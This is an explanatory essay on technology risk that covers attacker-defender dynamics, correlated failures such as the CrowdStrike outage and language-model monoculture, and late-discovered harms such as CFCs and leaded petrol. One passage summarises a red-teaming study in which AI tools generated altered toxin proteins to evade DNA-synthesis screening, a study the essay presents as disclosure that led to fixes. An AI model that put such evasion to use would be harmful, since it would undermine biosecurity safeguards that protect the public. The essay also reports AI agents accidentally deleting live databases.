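At first, better tools help the attacker find flaws that the defender has missed. Later, the defender finds almost all of them, leaving the attacker little to exploit. Someone who saw only the early stage would conclude that the technology favours attackers.

The example assumes that both sides search equally hard. If the attacker finds 99 percent of the flaws while the defender still finds only 1 percent, the attacker can use about 98 percent of all the flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this point about organisations with outdated security. Better defensive tools exist, but they don't protect a company that does not invest in them.

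The example also assumes that the number of flaws is limited and that a repair reaches everyone. Both assumptions are doubtful in biology. Sotos notes that influenza A has about 880 million possible variants that differ from the original in only two letters of the genetic code. Few would matter, but defenders can't prepare for each one separately. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, but people facing a new disease must detect and identify it, develop and test a remedy, and manufacture and distribute perhaps billions of doses before the disease has spread too far.

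*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) raises the further concern that even a very good AI model of proteins may not find a cure for a poison that someone designed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. This is only one study, and some defences, such as masks and clean indoor air, work against many airborne microbes at once. But the eventual advantage for defenders that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe may come late in biology, or not at all.

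### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

One biological defence, the screening of DNA orders, resembles software repair. AI can design a protein, but making it usually requires matching DNA, which most laboratories buy from specialist companies. Many of these companies use software to check whether an order would produce a known toxin or part of a dangerous microbe.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether AI could defeat the software that screens nucleic acid orders. They used freely available AI tools to generate about 76,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins. Science News reports that the software recognised nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the altered versions. The researchers worked with the screening companies to repair the software before publishing.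 According to the preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, the repaired tools missed an average of about 3 percent of the altered versions that computer methods had picked out as more likely to work.

The researchers did not make any of the proteins in a laboratory, so it is unclear whether the altered versions would have been harmful. Some of the 3 percent might do nothing, and the computer methods may also have misclassified working versions as nonfunctional. The miss rate is therefore not the chance of a successful attack, which would also require someone who wants to carry it out, a working protein, and the skill to produce and use it.

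Wide access to AI tools created the weakness in DNA screening and also let well-meaning researchers find it. The fix was quick because a few companies supply screening software to many DNA manufacturers. The fix helps only where manufacturers screen their orders, which laws could require. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, an outside expert noted that companies screen for proteins already known to be dangerous, and that predicting whether a new protein is dangerous is much harder.

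### Uses that the designers did not plan

Like the phonograph, AI agents have gained uses their makers did not plan. An agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs that let it read files, search the web, send messages or make payments. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. All use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to other software.

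Because the standard is open, anyone can write a tool without waiting for an AI company. In December 2024, for example, somebody published an unofficial tool that gave agents access to Google Calendar. Anthropic added its own version in April 2025, and OpenAI added one that August.

Software development tools made up 67 percent of all tools and 90 percent of downloads. Tools that take actions, such as editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27 to 65 percent of use in 16 months. Much of the increase came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. The makers of these tools could not list every possible use in advance. Most action tools support work of medium importance, but tools for financial transactions are growing quickly.

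AI also speeds up the writing of new tools. Developers publish tools in packages called servers, and the share of new servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6 percent in January 2025 to 62 percent in February 2026. Growth in uses therefore depends less on the number of programmers than it once did.

Giving a language model more tools creates more ways for it to fail. A model that can only write text may give bad advice about a database, but it can't delete one. Stein cites cases in which agents used in real organisations accidentally deleted live databases and exposed the records of hundreds of thousands of patients.

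These cases do not show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many tasks they completed safely. Stein measures use by downloads, which were available for only 3,854 servers and do not prove that an agent used the tool. The data also exclude private tools. The study is strong evidence that uses multiply outside the designers' control, but it does not measure harm per use.

An AI company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it has much less control over the tools customers connect to that model. A payment tool written for one company's model will usually work with a competitor's, so a customer who loses access to the first model can connect the tool to the second.

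## Common dependence: failures that reach many users at once

When many companies connect the same payment tool to their AI agents, a fault in that tool can disrupt all of them on the same day. Like the live anthrax shipments, these failures are correlated because they share a cause. Correlation makes the worst day worse without raising the average.

Suppose 100 hospitals each run their own computer system, and each system fails on 1 percent of days, independently of the others. Then suppose all 100 instead depend on one supplier whose service also fails on 1 percent of days.

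| | 100 separate systems | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals down per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with at least one hospital down | 63 percent | 1 percent |
| Days with ten or more hospitals down | 1 in 13 million | 1 percent |
| Typical worst day in a year | 5 hospitals down | 100 hospitals down |

A manager who looks only at her own hospital can't tell the two arrangements apart, because she has three or four bad days a year in both. Most real cases lie between these extremes. If n systems each fail with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, the standard deviation of the number that fail on one day is

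√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

For the 100 hospitals, this is about 1 when ρ is 0 and about 10 when ρ is 1. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to 3.3, so even a little sharing matters a good deal when there are many users.

The same number of failures can do more harm when they happen at once. If one hospital is down, ambulances can take its patients to another, but not if all 100 are down. A large supplier may, however, be more reliable than a hospital's own staff. If its service failed on only 0.1 percent of days, the hospitals would have 90 percent fewer failures in total, but they would still all go down together about once every three years.

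Failures can also reach many users through a cascade, where one failure causes the next. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give the example of a power cut that disables the internet, with the internet failure then causing more power cuts. They expect both cascades and failures from common dependence in AI, because companies build many products on a few foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt). A small defect in such a model can appear in every product built on it. They argue by analogy with other complex systems and do not estimate how often this happens.

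### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people design and run them. He had studied the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The main pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped, and the backup pumps could not replace them because someone had left two valves shut after maintenance. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened and then stuck. A control-room light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Cooling water was escaping through the valve, but the operators' instruments suggested that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling.

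Each of these failures was ordinary, but nobody had foreseen the combination. Perrow thought that two properties together make such accidents unavoidable. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts of the system affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. The second is tight coupling, in which each step follows quickly from the one before, with little slack to stop, wait or substitute something else. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can usually wait. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow called its accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, not because they are frequent.

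Safety devices do not always help, because they add parts that can fail or interact with others. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added for safety broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Perrow also argued that complex systems need operators who are free to work out what is happening, while tightly coupled ones need everyone to follow a drilled procedure immediately. He doubted that one organisation could do both.

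The theory gives a reason to expect more kinds of failure as a technology spreads into more connected uses. Ten components can form 45 pairs, and 100 can form 4,950. Most pairs never interact, but engineers cannot test every pair that might.

### The reply from high-reliability organisations

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study "high-reliability organisations", their term for organisations that run complex, tightly coupled systems and rarely have serious accidents. Their cases included US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant.

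On a carrier, officers normally give orders by rank. But when many aircraft are landing, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the immediate problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing that looks unsafe. This lets the crew combine drill with local judgement, which Perrow had thought very difficult. The organisations also train constantly, have people check each other's work, and reward those who report mistakes. Karl Weick and colleagues describe a seaman on the *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the deck. The carrier diverted its airborne planes until the crew found the tool, and the next day his commanders commended him at a ceremony.

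These studies show that good organisation can keep a dangerous system safe for a long time, but the researchers chose organisations that already had good records. Others may have used the same methods and failed. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal, which had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. He found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for a saboteur and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better.

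However, Perrow's theory is hard to refute because it gives no accident rate. A long safe period may only mean that the accident has not happened yet. Accidents that are inevitable in the long run can still become rare enough to accept. Commercial aviation is complex and often tightly coupled, yet its risk of death per boarding fell by a factor of more than 20 in four decades.

The high-reliability methods also require people who can see trouble coming and slow things down, as an aircraft carrier's crew can by waving off a landing. A software company's customers often can't stop an update, because it arrives on their computers automatically and takes effect within seconds.

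### The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike is a security company whose Falcon program checks computers for signs of attack. Falcon runs inside the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system, where it can monitor almost everything. But if Falcon crashes there, Windows crashes too. CrowdStrike sends Falcon new information about attackers' methods, sometimes several times a day.

The trouble began in February 2024, when CrowdStrike added a feature to Falcon that detects attacks misusing "named pipes", which programs use to pass data to each other. The feature defined 21 inputs, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20. The first few updates for the feature caused no problems because none made Falcon examine the 21st input.

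At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released an update to Windows computers around the world that made its Falcon software look for a missing input. Falcon read a part of memory it should not have used and crashed. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that an automatic checker should have rejected the update, but the checker had a bug, and CrowdStrike also relied on tests from March. A simple check on the size of the list of inputs would have prevented the crash, but TechTarget reports that CrowdStrike added one only six days later.

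CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Computers that were off during that time never received it, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million others had already crashed. They crashed again whenever they restarted, so most could not download the repair. Technicians had to start each of these in a special mode, often in person, and delete the faulty file. They also needed a long recovery key for every machine with an encrypted disk. By 29 July, about 99 percent of the affected copies of Falcon were back online.

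The 8.5 million machines were less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. The damage was wide because large organisations had installed Falcon on machines that many people relied on. Airlines cancelled more than 10,000 flights, and some American emergency call centres lost service. Insurers put the cost to the largest 500 American companies at $5.4 billion.

The best measurements are of hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34 percent. The researchers were already scanning hospitals' internet services to detect ransomware, which locks an organisation's data until it pays. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 had a direct role in patient care, such as access to scans, health records or fetal monitors. Most services were back within six hours, but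 about 8 percent took more than 48 hours.

One of the scans checked the connections through which hospitals share health records. In the two weeks before the outage, it found an average of 6 failures a day, with a standard deviation of 3.7. On 19 July it found 128, 33 standard deviations above the average. Nobody could have estimated that number from the previous two weeks' failures. The scans measured only whether services responded, so they do not show how many patients were harmed, and some hospitals may have kept working by other means.

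The outage partly fits Perrow's theory. It required a mismatch in the code, a bug in the checker, a missing check on the list, and an immediate release to everyone, and Falcon was itself a safety device. But the faults were not especially hard to understand or find. The technology executive John Marcato argued in Communications of the ACM's *How CrowdStrike Stopped Everything* that releasing the update to a small group of computers first would have kept the effect minimal, and CrowdStrike has since adopted staged updates. The outage is therefore stronger evidence about tight coupling than about systems being too complex to understand.

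A shared fault can take down many users on the same day, but how long each one stays down depends partly on how well it has prepared to recover. Delta Air Lines recovered more slowly than other airlines and put its losses at about $500 million. It sued CrowdStrike for negligence, and CrowdStrike answered that most of the damage came from Delta's own negligence.

### The case for shared software

Shared software can spread repairs as fast as it spreads faults. CrowdStrike sends out updates quickly because attackers change their methods quickly, and a customer who waits is exposed in the meantime. Two months before the WannaCry attack of May 2017, Microsoft had released a repair for the Windows flaw that the attack used, but many organisations had not installed it. WannaCry disrupted at least a third of the National Health Service trusts in England, according to the UK's National Audit Office.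 Because the victims all used Windows, Microsoft's repair could have protected all of them.

This invented example compares the two dangers. Suppose attackers discover ten new flaws a year, and each unrepaired flaw gives a hospital a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of a break-in that closes its systems for 20 days. If 100 hospitals each take 30 days to repair a flaw on their own, they will average 30 break-ins a year and lose 600 hospital-days. If a shared supplier repairs every flaw in one day, they will average one break-in a year and lose 20 hospital-days. Suppose the supplier also makes a mistake once a decade that closes all 100 hospitals for two days. This adds an average of 20 hospital-days a year, bringing the total to 40. The shared supplier therefore greatly reduces the average loss, but it is also the only arrangement likely to close every hospital at once.

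Different numbers could easily reverse this conclusion. A supplier that repairs flaws slowly, or makes a serious mistake every year, would lose much of its advantage. The CrowdStrike case also shows a limit to the defence, because the fault disabled the machines that needed the repair. Technicians took days to undo the damage that the update did in 78 minutes.

Keeping a second, different system as a backup would reduce the worst case, though the backup costs money and has its own flaws. If two systems each fail on 1 percent of days and their failures are independent, both will fail on only 1 day in 10,000. But their failures may not be independent, even if the systems come from different companies.

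### Algorithmic monoculture

In a monoculture, many users rely on the same, or nearly the same, component or model. The word comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a whole region's harvest if every field grows the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that sharing an algorithm can lead to worse decisions even without a shock like a crop disease.

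In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool of applicants. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm. The evaluators make independent mistakes, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

In a simplified example, one of three applicants is outstanding and the other two are equally ordinary. A correct ranking puts her first, and a mistaken one puts her last. Each firm's evaluator is right 50 percent of the time, and the algorithm is right 70 percent of the time. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring her.

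| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 37.5 percent | 32.5 percent |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 52.5 percent | 35 percent |

The 52.5 percent is the average of two equally likely cases. When the firm with the algorithm chooses first, it has a 70 percent chance of hiring her. When it chooses second, it hires her only if the rival missed her and the algorithm did not, a chance of 0.5 × 0.7, or 35 percent.

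Whatever the rival does, each firm does better with the algorithm, so both adopt it. Each then has a 35 percent chance of hiring her, compared with 37.5 percent if neither had adopted it. Their chances are lower because the shared algorithm makes both firms miss her 30 percent of the time, while two evaluators both miss her only 25 percent of the time. The firms would do best together if only one of them used the algorithm, since one of them would then hire her 85 percent of the time.

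The loss in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples is small. In one with three applicants, the firms' combined result is about 4 percent worse with the algorithm than with human evaluators. In another, with three firms and four applicants, each firm's average result falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators, the gain in accuracy outweighs the lost variety.

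Sharing a ranking is harmful when the danger is that everyone overlooks something good, but it can help when the danger is that someone picks something bad. Suppose instead that two applicants are good and one is bad, and a mistaken ranking puts the bad one first. If two firms share a ranking with a 50 percent chance of error, one of them will hire the bad applicant 50 percent of the time, and the other is then safe from hiring him. If they use independent rankings of the same accuracy, one of them will hire him 75 percent of the time.

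Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) put a limit on the loss in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, using a more general version of the model with any number of firms and sources of advice. When each firm chooses its source for its own benefit, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best combination of sources would achieve. This holds if no hire has negative value and each source is more likely to put two applicants in the right order than the wrong one. They find the result reassuring. It rules out a collapse, but it still allows a loss of up to half the value, which would be serious.

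Sharing a model can harm applicants even when it does not harm firms. Suppose that each of five employers wrongly rejects 20 percent of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five will reject the same qualified person only about 0.03 percent of the time. If they all use the same model, this will happen 20 percent of the time. As with the hospitals, the average number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but with a shared model they fall on the same people.

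Separate models may still fail the same people if companies train them on the same data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, consider a small group of qualified people missing from a dataset. If the group makes up one person in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37 percent chance of containing none of them. Every model trained on that sample may then reject the whole group, and training more models on it will not help. A sample of 5,000 people reduces the chance of missing the group to less than 1 percent. Training more models does help with mistakes caused by random choices in training, because those mistakes differ from model to model.

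### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. Agreement on correct answers is less informative, because any two good models will often agree on those.

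One dataset, from a Stanford project called HELM, covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions. Each question had three wrong answers, so if two models both answered wrongly and chose at random, they would pick the same wrong answer a third of the time. The average pair did so about 60 percent of the time. In a larger dataset of 349 models, from the AI platform Hugging Face, most questions had ten options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected by chance.

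Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also made mistakes that were more alike, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these shared features. If that pattern continues, companies that all buy the best available model will see their models' mistakes become more alike as models improve, even if they buy from different suppliers.

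Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring with 20 models that rated real résumés. Each of 20 employers interviewed the quarter of applicants that a randomly chosen model rated highest, and about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the 20 rankings had been random and independent, only 0.3 percent would have got none. Some of the excluded applicants were surely a poor fit for the job, so not all of the difference is harm. In another simulation, employers made worse hires when they all used one randomly chosen model than when they used a variety. They made the best hires when they used the latest model from each company. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy made up for the lost variety.

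### Hard questions or shared blind spots

The comparison with chance assumes that all wrong answers are equally tempting, which is rarely true of a multiple-choice test. Suppose that 75 percent of wrong responses go to one plausible option and the other two options get 12.5 percent each. Two models that make their mistakes independently will then agree

0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² = 59 percent

of the time, almost exactly the figure in the HELM data. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that their measure ignores such differences, and that some questions are harder than others.

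Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, examined how much this matters. Two of them had worked on the earlier papers, Nikhil Garg with Kim and Manish Raghavan with Kleinberg. They used a method from educational testing, which predicts each response from the ability of the person or model and the features of the question:

chance of a correct response = Φ(a × θ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ converts the result into a probability. They applied the formula to each answer option separately to account for tempting wrong answers as well. They then subtracted the predictions from the actual responses and checked whether the remainders for any two models were still correlated.

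Models in both datasets appeared strongly correlated until the calculation accounted for question difficulty, which shrank the correlations substantially and made some slightly negative. On this reading, the models mostly fail together because the same questions are hard for all of them, just as students who have never met might miss the same questions on an exam.

A second experiment supports the opposite reading. Jo and colleagues repeated the calculation using only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, and these models appeared almost unrelated. As they added models from other companies, the OpenAI models began to look correlated again. This happens because the method estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the dataset has learned the same falsehood, the method will classify the question as hard and attribute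 the shared error to that difficulty.

The HELM data therefore fit both readings. When nearly all the models get a question wrong, the question may be hard or the models may share a blind spot, and the answers would look the same either way. More elaborate statistics alone cannot solve the problem, because Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions can explain any pattern of agreement without assuming that the models share anything. The Hugging Face data are more informative because they include hundreds of open models from many contributors. These models cluster more by developer and family than by skill in particular subjects, and Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture is present. They do not say how much of the 42 percent it accounts for.

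Better evidence would need models whose training data overlap much less and a measure of difficulty that does not come from the models, such as the error rates of human experts. Neither would be perfect. For example, people and models may find different things hard.

A similar problem affects *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two people who independently guessed about 50 percent every time would have almost perfectly correlated errors, because both would be about 50 points too low whenever the event happened and about 50 points too high whenever it did not. The correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence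 of a shared bias.

If two models fail on the same task, the second is no backup for the first, whether the task was hard or both had learned the same mistake. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes two recent studies that found the same pattern in programs written by AI. In one of them, a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. For example, if each program failed 10 percent of the time, a majority vote would fail less than 1 percent of the time if the failures were independent, but more than 5 percent of the time with less than half of that improvement.

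The right remedy for shared failures depends on their cause. Buying from more companies could reduce failures that come from a shared design or dataset, but it would do little to reduce failures on tasks that are hard for every current model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of suppliers can overstate the variety among models. A hospital that wants a second model to check the first would learn more by testing both on its own cases and counting how often they fail together.

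## Late discovery: harms found after a technology is entrenched

A hospital can test how often two AI models fail together before it relies on either, but it can't test in advance for a harm that takes ten years to appear. By then many more people may use the technology, and it may be entrenched, meaning that so much depends on it that it is hard to change or withdraw.

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," and that once the need is plain, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. Writers now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

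People lack the knowledge to control a technology early on because it is still changing. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people build it into products, use it on a large scale and fit it into their social and economic life. By then, other things have come to depend on it, so people lack the power to control it. Collingridge's example was lead in petrol. Carmakers had designed high-compression engines that needed it, so a government that wanted to remove the lead also had to deal with engines and refineries.

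The dilemma describes a tendency with exceptions. Sometimes people know about a harm early and go ahead anyway, and sometimes a society withdraws a technology that seemed indispensable. Two products developed by the American engineer Thomas Midgley provide an example of each.

### How far use grows before a harm shows

If use doubles every T years and a harm takes L years to show, then between adoption and discovery

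growth in use = 2^(L/T)

If use doubles every year and a harm takes ten years to discover, use grows in that time by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. A product that began with 100,000 users would have about 102 million when the harm was discovered.

| Use doubles every | Harm shows after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 32 | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| 2 years | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 |
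| 5 years | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 10 years | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |

Halving the time it takes to find the harm reduces the growth exactly as much as halving the speed of spread, and either change reduces 1,024 to 32.

The first cases can also be badly misleading about the scale of the harm. Suppose the number of users doubles every year and every user falls ill ten years after starting. When the first patients see their doctors, there are 1,024 times as many users as there were ten years earlier. If the damage to the other users is already done, these patients are about 0.1 percent of the eventual toll, but if stopping prevents the illness, most of the others can still escape it.

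The formula stops working when growth slows. A product with 100 million users can't double ten times, because there are only about eight billion people. The delay in discovering a harm may also shorten as use grows, but only if someone can connect the harm with the product. A harm that affects one user in 100,000 is invisible among 1,000 users but may be obvious among 100 million.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

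Refrigerators in the 1920s used ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and leaks of these gases killed people. In 1928 Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors found a replacement among the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. At a meeting of the American Chemical Society in 1930, Midgley inhaled the new gas and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable.

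CFCs were safer for people near a refrigerator than the refrigerants they replaced. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, spray cans, foams and solvents too. According to industry figures, production of the two main CFCs rose from about 40,000 tonnes in 1950 to about 800,000 tonnes in 1974, doubling roughly every five and a half years.

The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen made them dangerous in the atmosphere. Almost nothing near the ground breaks them down, so they last for decades and drift up into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

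Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction leaves the chlorine atom unchanged and able to react again, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published this mechanism in 1974, 44 years after Midgley's candle demonstration.

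No safety test in 1930 would have found the danger of CFCs, because one leaking refrigerator does no measurable damage to the ozone layer. The harm came from millions of tonnes that built up over decades. Use was doubling every five and a half years, so about half of all the CFCs ever released had been released in the five and a half years before Molina and Rowland described the problem. Even James Lovelock, the scientist who first detected CFCs throughout the atmosphere, wrote in 1973 that they posed no conceivable hazard. The original sale of CFCs is therefore a very clear case of good-faith deployment.

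Nobody can count the people CFCs have harmed, because doctors can't tell which skin cancers CFCs caused. In 1996 Harry Slaper and colleagues modelled skin cancer in the United States and north-west Europe. They projected that without restrictions on CFCs, its incidence would rise up to fourfold by 2100. Under the rules governments had agreed by 1992, the increase would peak at almost 10 percent around 2060, about 60 years after the ozone layer was thinnest. Changes in sunbathing habits could easily hide a rise of that size.

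### How countries withdrew CFCs

The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, but producers disputed the science and other uses kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 required a complete phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol.

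A 2022 United Nations assessment found that countries had phased out nearly 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol. It projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over the Antarctic. Rich countries stopped producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) 22 years after the 1974 warning about them, and the ozone layer over the Antarctic is expected to take about 70 years from then to recover.

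CFCs were entrenched in that hundreds of millions of machines used them, but people wanted cold food and working spray cans and did not care which gas they contained. Spray can makers could switch to hydrocarbons or hand pumps at once. Refrigeration needed new chemicals and redesigned compressors, which industry could develop within a few years.

The producers also stood to gain from a ban. A few chemical companies made nearly all CFCs, and DuPont made about a quarter. These companies were the most likely to sell the replacements, which would cost more and which few customers would buy while CFCs were legal. DuPont shelved much of its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, resumed it in 1986, and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs.

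The treaty gave countries that might have preferred to stay out reasons to join. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members, poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund financed by rich countries covered their conversion costs. Governments could also tighten the schedule as evidence came in. This proved essential, because in Slaper's model the original 1987 cuts would still have let skin cancer double by 2100. Monitoring continued after the phase-out. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

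One treaty isn't enough evidence to show which of these conditions was indispensable. The strongest candidate is the availability of substitutes, since without them the trade rules would have required countries to give up refrigeration. The polio vaccine switch went wrong partly because the substitute was in short supply. Substitutes can cause late harms too. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced many CFCs, don't deplete the ozone layer but trap a great deal of heat, and in 2016 governments amended the treaty to reduce their use.

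### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Midgley found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped "knock", the badly timed combustion that damages engines and limits their power. Leaded petrol went on sale in Ohio in February 1923. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and a scientist at the US Public Health Service had warned about the new additive in 1922. Midgley spent part of early 1923 recovering from lead poisoning.

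In October 1924, five workers died after exposure to tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey, and workers at other plants also died. The producers suspended sales in 1925 while the Surgeon General held an inquiry. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public and the government noticed. His prediction anticipated the dilemma that Collingridge described in 1980.

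The inquiry's expert committee examined 252 men in Ohio, mostly drivers and garage workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. It added that years of widespread use might create very different conditions, and it wanted the government to keep investigating. The government left most of that work to the industry. Robert Kehoe, an industry-paid scientist, dominated research on the subject for about 40 years.

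By the mid-1930s, about 90 percent of American petrol contained lead. The geochemist Clair Patterson argued in 1965 that people carried far more lead than was natural, and in 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues linked moderate exposure in children to lower intelligence scores. By then, the withdrawal of leaded petrol had already begun because most new American cars from 1975 had catalytic converters to clean their exhaust, and lead ruins these converters. Between surveys in 1976–80 and 1988–91, the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by 78 percent. The United States finished banning leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it.

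In 2022 Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 per person. Much of that lead came from petrol, and some from paint and pipes. The total is approximate because the researchers inferred exposure before 1976 from records of petrol use. The fall in blood lead is stronger evidence that petrol was a major source, because doctors measured it as lead was phased out of petrol.

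Good faith requires reasonable care as well as good intentions. By that test, the early sales of leaded petrol look doubtful, and the later decades of industry-controlled research look worse. Some of the sellers may have believed that traces of lead in exhaust were harmless, and after 1926 they could point to the committee. Nobody had yet measured subtle damage to children's brains. But the companies began selling a known poison before anyone had studied its effect on the public, and they marketed it as "Ethyl", a name that did not mention lead. General Motors researchers also knew of an alternative, ethanol, which prevented knock but which the company could not patent.

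Collingridge's account therefore only partly fits leaded petrol. It explains why removal took so long, but not the failure to act in 1923, when change was easy and there was already a reason for it. An independent body with the money to follow drivers and children for ten years might have found the harm much earlier. For CFCs, the scientific knowledge such a body would have needed did not yet exist.

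### Loss of skill through AI

A technology can also become entrenched because people forget how to manage without it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 77 percent of physicians were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that began using such a tool in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the tool was introduced, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could see how the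 doctors performed without it.

In the three months before the AI tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 colonoscopies done without AI. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

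The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. He also doubted that doctors with almost three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

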